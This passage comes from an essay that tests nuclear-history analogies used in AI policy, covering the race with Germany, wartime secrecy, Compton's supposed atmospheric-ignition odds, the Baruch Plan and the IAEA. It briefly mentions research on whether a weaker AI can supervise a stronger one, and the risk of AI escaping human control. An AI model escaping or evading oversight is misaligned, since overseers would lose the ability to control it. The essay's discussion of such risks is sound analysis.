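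The Manhattan Project also managed newspaper coverage by hiring William Laurence of the *New York Times* to write articles that other papers could use as sources or copy. In *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, Drollette (2026) describes a campaign that presented atomic power as benevolent and played down the human toll.

By 1946 critics were questioning the bombings, and Conant wanted someone to answer them. He turned to Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, whose article *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* appeared in *Harper's* in 1947. McGeorge Bundy, who later helped keep the missile secret, wrote most of it, working from a memorandum by his father, Stimson's assistant. According to History News Network, Groves and several other officials edited the draft. Major newspapers and magazines reprinted the article, and in 1957 a U.S. Army history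 still called it the "first authoritative explanation" of the decision.

Stimson called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Stimson on the Bomb*, the alternative he described was an invasion of Japan, which he expected to cause a million American casualties. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in the decision, contrasts this stark choice with the less certain outlook of spring 1945. Conant had also wanted the article to argue that the atomic scientists "raised no protest". Mother Jones points out that this was untrue. Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had argued against using the bomb.

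The historian John Dower calls the resulting story the "heroic" narrative, in contrast to a "tragic" one. Kuznick writes that Conant and Stimson shaped it and that every postwar president up to Bill Clinton reaffirmed it. Wright's speech in Los Alamos belongs to the same tradition.

### Three meanings of "myth"

Critics call all these accounts myths, but they use the word for falsehoods, omissions and contested interpretations. The popular version of the missile crisis contains all three. It describes a confrontation at sea that did not happen. It leaves out the Jupiter trade, a decisive part of the story, though many of the details it includes could be accurate. It also claims that Khrushchev gave way because he feared an attack, which historians still dispute.

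A falsehood is the simplest error to deal with. If an argument depends on an event that did not happen, it fails unless someone finds another reason for its conclusion.

An omission is harder to detect, because every sentence may pass a fact check. Bundy defended his denials of a missile deal by writing that "in the narrowest sense what we said was usually true". The Smyth Report also misleads by omission, but without the intent to deceive that Bundy half admits. Readers of such an account need to ask what its author was unable or unwilling to include, and whether the conclusion still holds when it is included. The omission often affects the second of an analogy's four premises, the one about causes. Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev withdrew, but the missile deal casts doubt on whether firmness alone was the reason.

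A contested interpretation may turn out to be right. Historians who have read the same papers disagree about whether the United States needed the bomb to avoid an invasion, so a critic who dismisses Stimson's view as a myth is overclaiming too. In *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, Gavin finds it plausible that nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, but he complains that scholars build on this belief as if they had proved it, when it is very hard to establish why something did not happen. People can reasonably base an analogy on a contested interpretation if they say it is contested and lower their confidence to match. Presenting it as settled is a record error, because the disagreement is part of the documented record.

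### Rhodes and his readers in AI

Many people in AI know the Manhattan Project through one book, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). *Notes on Dark Sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the book as popular reading in recent years, especially after *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays that predicted a new Manhattan Project for AI. Academic work often covers the same period. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several studies of the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in 1945.

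Rhodes's long, well-researched book gives far more of the record than Smyth or Stimson did. Readers run into trouble when they look to it for an answer that one case cannot give. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people at AI companies keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, when many of them think it might destroy civilisation. He considers the bomb perhaps the only precedent that can help, and writes that he "parsed the book for answers".

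He finds several reasons, including that scientific discoveries cannot be held back, that the enemy will build the weapon anyway, that states want it as a mark of power, and that even people who understand the danger cannot quite believe in it. He concludes that superintelligence is "extremely likely" to be built if it is feasible, because some of the same dynamics are at work today. He admits that his list is partial and "probably defective", and that some things are different this time.

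His reasons may well explain why the physicists carried on, but they are much weaker evidence that people always will. Relying on Rhodes alone is a selection error, because the book covers only a weapon that was built. To show that such motives make a project close to inevitable, Tallarita would also need to look at abandoned projects and check whether the same motives were missing.

Some of Tallarita's evidence also comes from long after the event. He quotes the physicist James Chadwick, who said in 1969 that he had realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was "inevitable". Wellerstein warns that memoirs of the bomb are unreliable because attitudes before and after Hiroshima differed so much. Tallarita also quotes a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, which is better evidence and more cautious. They thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon,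 and proposed a British bomb as a counter-threat.

Tallarita also asks why the scientists built something that they knew could wipe out humanity. As Tooze pointed out, a threat on that scale arrived only with the hydrogen bomb, the subject of Rhodes's sequel, *Dark Sun*. The LessWrong post recommends the sequel as the closer match for AI today because it covers a race against a communist rival, leaks from the leading laboratory and a shortage of computing power. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023), a blog post that also looks for lessons about AI, had already drawn the bleak lesson from the hydrogen bomb that any weapon that can be built apparently will be. A reader of the sequel would correct Tallarita's mistake about the danger, but would still be studying a weapon that somebody built.

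## The Manhattan Project as a model for building AI

People who use the Manhattan Project as a guide for AI mostly remember a race that the Allies won, a secret that physicists kept from Hitler, and a calculation showing that the first test would not set fire to the atmosphere. All three stories differ from the historical record, though some of the arguments based on them are stronger than others.

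### The race with Germany

In the popular version of the Manhattan Project's history, the Allies narrowly beat Nazi Germany to the bomb. Wright relied on this story in February 2025 when he called AI the next such race. The story is right that Germany started first. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the end of April 1939 the German war office had a secret uranium project. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), written partly for people who work on AI, reports that the Americans had only a badly run committee for most of the next three years.

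Germany then dropped out. Early in 1942, with the war turning against it, the German army chose to focus on weapons it could use soon, and a state research council took over the uranium work. In June, the armaments minister, Albert Speer, discussed a bomb with the physicists. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that they thought it would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and that Hitler decided against an all-out effort. That month, the U.S. Army was setting up the Manhattan Project.

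Speer backed the V-2 rocket instead. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) estimates that the rocket cost about 2 billion marks and the Manhattan Project about 2 billion dollars, and that these sums put a similar strain on the German and American economies. The whole German nuclear programme cost about 10 million marks, 0.5% of the rocket's cost.

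Historians still disagree about what the German scientists were trying to do. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never understood how a bomb would function and that nobody asked them to find out. They conclude that Germany never had a bomb programme that could fail. Both sides agree that Germany made no industrial effort, and that alone shows the Allies had no close competitor.

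The Allies found this out before the war ended. In November 1944, Alsos, an American mission that followed the armies through Europe looking for nuclear research, captured papers in Strasbourg that persuaded its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that there was no German bomb. Some officials still wanted to be sure. Rehman (2025) recounts in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that on 18 December the former baseball player Moe Berg, posing as a physics graduate, attended a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known physicist. Berg had a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that a bomb was close, but he decided that it didn't.

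Work at Los Alamos continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project with the British team, asked to leave once he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds at that point. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published forty years later, Rotblat wrote that many others stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb.

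Rotblat also recalled General Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. A remark remembered after four decades is weak evidence by itself, but Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy. If so, Groves had a reason to build the bomb besides the German threat almost from the start, and that reason remained after the news from Strasbourg.

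Critics of the AI companies also draw lessons from these scientists. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a moral and political responsibility. Scott's *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026) describes an open letter in which AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asks people at frontier AI companies to consider leaving.

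The record supports only half of the claim about scientists' influence. They had a great deal when they wanted governments to start building a bomb, but much less when they wanted to restrain its use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender on publicly stated terms before using the bomb. According to Ord, the petition never reached Truman, and Groves fired many of its signers.

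Rotblat's departure did not change the timetable either, and security officers made him promise not to tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. A researcher who resigns from an AI company today can at least say so in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic helped set off an online panic about human extinction. Scientists who object now may therefore be able to achieve more than the poor results of 1945 suggest.

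### The missile gap, and China

Americans misjudged a rival again in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That year a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the United States was about to fall behind. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union then had between 10 and 25 launchers. The usual figure today is four, when the United States already had dozens.

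Some opponents of an AI race argue from these two cases that the race with China may be imaginary too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, in a sponsored magazine article, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Booz Allen sells to the Pentagon, so it has a financial interest in such a contest, as missile makers did in 1958, but that does not make the claim false.

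The two false alarms show that capable, well-informed people can be badly wrong about a rival. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because opponents of racing picked them. The Soviet Union did build an atomic bomb, in 1949, and then a hydrogen bomb, and leaving those out is a selection error. The evidence about China is also much better than the evidence about Germany was. Chinese companies publish AI models that anyone can test, so nobody has to guess whether they are capable. It is harder for outsiders to see whether the Chinese government is making an all-out effort to reach AGI first.

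The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says China is ahead but attributes its success to talent and steady research funding, which are nearly the opposite of a three-year emergency programme. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, objects that AI has no clear endpoint like a working bomb, and that the country with the best model may not be the one that benefits most. CNAS thus alleges an error in the comparison itself, which would weaken Wright's argument even if Germany had been six months behind in building a bomb.

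Defenders of the race can fairly reply that the Allies in the 1940s could not have known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Otto Frisch, who with Rudolf Peierls wrote the memorandum that started the British programme, later said that the idea was fairly obvious and that some German scientists had very probably had it too. Ord thinks that racing was reasonable on the evidence at the time. Einstein, who had signed a letter urging Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would not succeed, but he could not have known that in 1939.

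I find this persuasive for 1942. -- 

It is less persuasive for the next two years. Ord finds it surprising how little the Americans and British spied on the German programme, given how much they feared it. Their ignorance of the programme also created new dangers. In 1943, afraid that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, some leading scientists began working out how to make such a weapon themselves, and stopped only when they decided that a German attack of this kind was unlikely.

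The United States brought forward a race with the Soviet Union by racing Germany, which had withdrawn from the contest. Ord notes that Soviet leaders expanded their programme in 1942, when spies told them about the Allied work, and again after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible. This weakens the other reply, which is that because the Soviet Union followed, the United States was right to build the bomb first whatever Germany did.

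The correction doesn't affect the commission's claim that concentrated money and priority get results. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before September 1942 and more than a hundred times as much in the next three, and it had a weapon at the end. A mistaken belief in a race can increase funding as effectively as a correct one. But the history does undermine using a race as the only justification. A government that builds AGI because of China needs two things the Manhattan Project lacked: a way to check what China is doing, and a decision in advance about what it would do if China turned out to be less of a threat than feared.

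### Secrecy

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies should guard their technical discoveries far more closely. His example was a measurement of graphite that American physicists kept secret in 1940. In his account, German physicists got the same measurement wrong, had no published figure to correct them, and took a path that doomed their programme.

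Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was behind that secrecy. Katja Grace studied his campaign for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, to find out whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions. Szilard patented the chain reaction in 1934. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, but the patent did neither.

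His next attempt came closer. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely result and Szilard by assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety, where AI researchers thought the conservative assumption was slow progress and safety researchers thought it was fast progress.

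Fermi gave way in March, when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. That left Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot-Curie in February, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, and the French published their first result when no cable came. On 31 March a friend of Szilard's sent one, proposing that physicists submit papers to journals as usual but ask for printing to be delayed, and that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark share the results privately.

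Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, he doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He had also read a mistaken press report that a group in Washington had announced the French result. His final cable read: "Question studied my opinion is to publish now regards." On 22 April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. The estimate was high enough to make a chain reaction look feasible, and within weeks scientists in Britain and Germany were writing to their governments.

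The Americans tried again in 1940, after war had broken out, and this time they succeeded. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within a few weeks physicists were censoring the whole field in the United States without government involvement. Weart takes this as evidence that scientists can censor themselves when the danger is great enough. It is fair evidence, but German troops were overrunning France at the time, and few AI researchers feel a similar threat.

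Fermi's graphite measurement was one of the results withheld that spring. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite from Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbed too many. The Germans turned to heavy water, which came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart thought publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

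*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. It recalculates the wartime results with modern data and finds that Bothe measured his sample fairly well. The problem was the graphite, which contained more boron than any graphite Fermi considered, and boron strongly absorbs neutrons. Bothe burned some of the graphite and tested the ash to allow for impurities, but much of the boron escaped as gas, a process chemists did not understand until the 1950s. He therefore attributed the absorption to the carbon. A few months later another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, did detect the boron.

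American manufacturers could make graphite from an unusually pure Pennsylvania petroleum coke, while German imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans could have learned from Fermi's figure that their graphite was impure, but they would still have had nothing better to use. They might have tried harder to find a purer source, so keeping the figure secret may have had some value. Ord, who accepts the older story of a German mistake, gives another reason to doubt that the secrecy mattered. Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed.

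Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper describing how a reactor could turn uranium into what we now call plutonium. German scientists worked out the same idea that July. Grace seems right that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because that project fell behind for other reasons. AI companies may have good reasons to protect their discoveries, but Aschenbrenner's example does not show that one withheld result decided the contest.

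Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. John Cairncross, a British official, passed Moscow a summary of the main British report on the bomb in September 1941, and Klaus Fuchs later sent detailed plans from Los Alamos. One Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages. Soviet scientists also learned from censorship when they noticed that a sentence about reactors had disappeared between two printings of the Smyth Report. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

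Ord concludes that an AI laboratory with security as good as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas within two months to two years. A company that planned to build powerful AI first and use its lead to make the AI safe might then have no lead, so he argues that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. He concedes that only the Soviets spied this well, and that they had many communist sympathisers to recruit. On the other hand, Soviet spies could not steal a uranium plant, while someone who steals an AI model's trained parameters has most of the finished product. On this point, the wartime record probably makes secrecy look easier than it would be for AI.

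### The odds of burning the atmosphere

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an extremely powerful AI. He named it after Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the early bomb research. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. According to the story behind the name, Compton let the first nuclear test go ahead after learning that the odds of igniting the atmosphere were slightly under three in a million.

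Scientists did fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing heat that would cause more fusion and spread the reaction around the world. Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, who wrote in his memoirs that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Teller and the others soon concluded from further calculations that it could not happen. The Germans had a similar worry about fission. Speer recalled that Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction might run out of control, and that Hitler joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

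The number appeared much later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the *American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. According to her article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculation came out slightly lower. No known wartime document contains the figure. Compton may have meant only that the chance was negligible, and Buck may have misunderstood him. Later writers have garbled the figure further. The Guardian's report gave the odds as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's article.

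Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem in 1942 and then headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the number in 1976. He wrote that igniting the atmosphere was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was simply impossible. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* softens this a little, saying his calculation showed that such a fire was "almost certainly impossible". It also mentions that, just before the test, Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would destroy the world or only New Mexico.

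The fullest surviving calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in 1946, a year after the test. They compared the energy that nitrogen fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. A fire could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than seemed likely, the losses were always larger. The gains came closest to the losses at a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could reach, and even there the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. Nobody can convert that safety margin into odds without knowing how likely the assumptions were to be wrong. The three physicists recommended further work because the argument was complex and they had little experimental data.

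Ord cites a later mistake at Los Alamos. In 1954, scientists there predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. It released three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Physicists of the same calibre could have made a comparable mistake in 1942, when they knew less and secrecy kept outsiders from checking their work. Bethe was right that the laws of physics either allow the atmosphere to burn or do not, but anyone deciding whether to run the test still had to consider the chance that he had miscalculated.

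Tegmark's proposal does not depend on what Compton said to Buck. If a company is about to impose a risk on everyone, people can reasonably ask how large it thinks the risk is. The story does give the proposal a standard for acceptable risk, but that standard loses its authority once the history is corrected. Axios reports that researchers now publicly put the odds of AI catastrophe at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. Since Compton may never have set that limit, anyone who wants to hold AI companies to it has to defend the figure on its merits.

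The analogy also gives the impression that scientists know how to calculate the risk of losing control of an AI system. The bomb physicists could write down where energy came from and where it went, but nobody has an equivalent equation for whether an AI system will escape control. Tegmark and three of his students had models play games against each other to estimate how often a weaker AI could successfully supervise a stronger one. Using those results to estimate the risk to humanity takes a great deal of judgement. An AI company's estimate would take at least as much, and the company would have an interest in a low number.

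The documented calculation may be a better model than the invented odds. The physicists who did it stated their assumptions, chose pessimistic ones and showed the margin of safety, so that another physicist could check for mistakes. Ord suggests that even under wartime secrecy they could have added a red team to make the strongest case against going ahead and a second group to work on the problem independently. AI companies could do both without agreeing on a single probability.

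### Gibbons and the people in charge

Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have examined parts of the comparison too little, including the Manhattan Project framing. She wants the U.S. government to have "space and time" to deal with the threats from advanced AI, but officials who believe they are in a wartime race will be reluctant to allow that. The history of the German programme supports her case, since the Allies had more time than they thought. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, suspects that such analogies also console people, because everyone knows the story turned out well for the side telling it.

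Gibbons keeps one part of the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Gibbons sees a similar danger in letting the heads of a few companies decide when to release powerful AI models, although the harm from a model would come later and through the people who misuse it.

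A new Manhattan Project would not obviously remove that danger. Roosevelt confined decisions about the bomb to a small committee, and most members of Congress learned what they had been funding only after Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to discuss policy at all. Ord considers this a large mistake because the scientists had thought about the consequences more carefully than the politicians had. Copying this arrangement for AI would move the decisions from a few executives to a few officials.

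## The Baruch Plan, the IAEA and the spread of nuclear weapons

People in AI have also found a model in the efforts to decide who should control the bomb after Hiroshima. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most advanced AI would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea a month later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also pointed to the agency as an example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer.

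Altman still makes the comparison. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* quotes him as saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "may need something like the IAEA". In July he proposed a US-led international forum on AI and named the IAEA as one of its models, along with aviation safety rules and financial standards.

The other two have recently made their case differently. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. He does not mention the IAEA. In November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next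 day he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, like aviation and medicine, "because we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

These proposals tend to assume a simple story in which Hiroshima shocked governments into creating an inspectorate and the inspectors stopped the bomb from spreading. Advocates seldom state it explicitly. Two sceptics, Klyman and Piliero (2024), state it most clearly in *AI and the A-bomb*, where they write that nuclear governance "was a response to the nuclear annihilation of Hiroshima and Nagasaki" and that the world managed to prevent the weapons from spreading.

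Governments responded to Hiroshima by trying to put atomic energy under international control, but that attempt collapsed within about a year. The IAEA came from a different plan with a different main purpose, and it got most of its inspection powers decades later.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to study how to control the technology. The US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out an American position, and the committee gave the job to a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of these years written with AI in mind, describes the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

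Oppenheimer's group concluded that inspections would not be enough. If every country could mine and refine uranium for peaceful purposes, each would be close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors would have to guess what its government intended. The group proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium, run the mines and refineries, and have a monopoly on everything with a military use. Countries could run their own power plants on "denatured" fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no single state would end up with all of them if the scheme broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

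This was far more ambitious than an inspectorate. It also relied partly on a technical mistake, because nobody can denature uranium in the way the consultants hoped.

Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to represent the United States on the UN commission, presented the official version on 14 June. He began, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). He kept the outline of the report but changed some of its most sensitive parts.

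Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to remove the veto on atomic matters, so that no permanent member of the Security Council could block its own punishment. He insisted on a survey of Soviet uranium resources as the first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Soviet Union would have given up secrets at the start, while the United States could still withdraw having given up very little. Baruch also returned mining and refining to private companies.

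Much of the argument over the Baruch Plan was about the formal veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think was probably worthless. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules. The order of the plan's steps mattered more because it determined which side would be exposed if the other cheated.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan with the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. Only the United States had any such weapons. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended its chances. *you need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a retelling for AI readers, says the negotiations lasted until 1949.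 The commission did keep meeting, but Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope of agreement they had and were negotiating for propaganda.

### Who killed it

Historians divide the blame in different ways. Some put much of it on Baruch. Gregg Herken regards Baruch's version of the plan as more hawkish than the report it was based on, and Shane Maddock suggests that Baruch may have designed it as an obvious propaganda ploy. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress Soviet motives. They argue that Moscow did not expect anyone to accept the Gromyko plan and hoped to score points and perhaps learn more about the American programme. The Soviet Union had stepped up its bomb programme after Hiroshima, before either plan existed.

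Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected different things from the talks. They add that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American one, so this assessment could still change.

People who cite the Baruch Plan in the AI debate usually attribute its failure to a single cause. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports a different explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. If sovereignty was the obstacle, any intrusive AI treaty would face it too, whereas concern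 about American dominance would be a problem for proposals like Altman's, for a forum that the United States would lead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) finds that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want the United States to set the terms.

Both diagnoses may be partly right. But if several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, removing one would not have saved it, and neither group can show that its remedy would have worked in 1946.

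The popular version is right that the shock was real. Byrnes was initially a hardliner but came to support international control when he found that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. For a few months, people inside the only government with atomic weapons seriously considered giving them up. Zaidi and Dafoe take this as evidence that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough, though they describe the support as "tenuous and cynical". They also say 1946 was unusual because a catastrophic war had just ended and everyone had seen what the weapon did to two cities. Supporters of an AI treaty have nothing comparable to point to yet.

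### An agency to spread the technology

When President Eisenhower made his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb. Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers donate uranium to an international agency, which would share it out for electricity, medicine and farming. Oppenheimer's group had wanted to keep dangerous nuclear technology out of national control, but Eisenhower wanted more countries to use it for peaceful purposes.

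The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. Under its statute, its first task is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for military purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) says governments set up the agency "to police civilian nuclear energy", which was part of its job but came second to promoting it.

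The IAEA had little to police at first. The United States and other suppliers preferred to sell reactors and fuel directly, on their own terms, so little material passed through the agency. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. India led the opposition to anything stronger, objecting that countries with nuclear weapons faced no inspections themselves, and the Soviet Union sided with India for several years.

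The agency also had no power over existing arsenals. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) points out that in the 1940s and 1950s people saw the growth of arsenals and the spread of weapons to new countries as closely related problems. The IAEA dealt only with the spread to new countries. The United States had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, and by 1959, two years after the agency opened, the nuclear stockpile had passed 10,000.

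Promoting civilian nuclear technology had its own risks. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, in return for a promise of peaceful use. IAEA inspectors had no right to check whether India kept that promise. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion.

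This history is closer to Altman's proposal than the popular version is. His forum would make AI "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", and Axios' summary describes access to models and markets as the leverage. Atoms for Peace offered roughly the same bargain. India's reactor shows the weakness of such a bargain, because once Canada had delivered the reactor, it could only refuse further help. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers is better placed, because it can cut off a customer in minutes. A company that lets customers download the model is in Canada's position or a worse one, since customers can also copy the model.

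### The treaty, and what the inspectors missed

Countries began signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, and it took effect in 1970. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology.

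According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Boudreaux and colleagues think the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because each superpower could by then destroy the other, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that AI has reached a comparable point. If they are right, the interests of the two strongest countries changed between 1946 and 1968, while fear of the bomb stayed much the same.

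The IAEA's board approved the rules for these "comprehensive" safeguards in 1971. The rules formally covered all of a country's nuclear material, but in practice inspectors mostly visited the sites its government had declared, counted the material there and compared it with the accounting records.

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and passed its inspections for years. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found that Iraq had been secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly, in buildings they had no routine reason to enter. One of the methods used giant electromagnets, as the Manhattan Project had at Oak Ridge. In June 1991, when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying the equipment away, Iraqi guards fired over their heads.

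The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including their uranium mines and the factories that make parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces to check for traces of uranium or plutonium. Acceptance is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

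Iran is not among them. It stopped applying the protocol in 2021. In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors from Iran. Apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, they had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

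### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a future president might face as many as 25. There are nine today, and admirers of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty often credit it with the difference.

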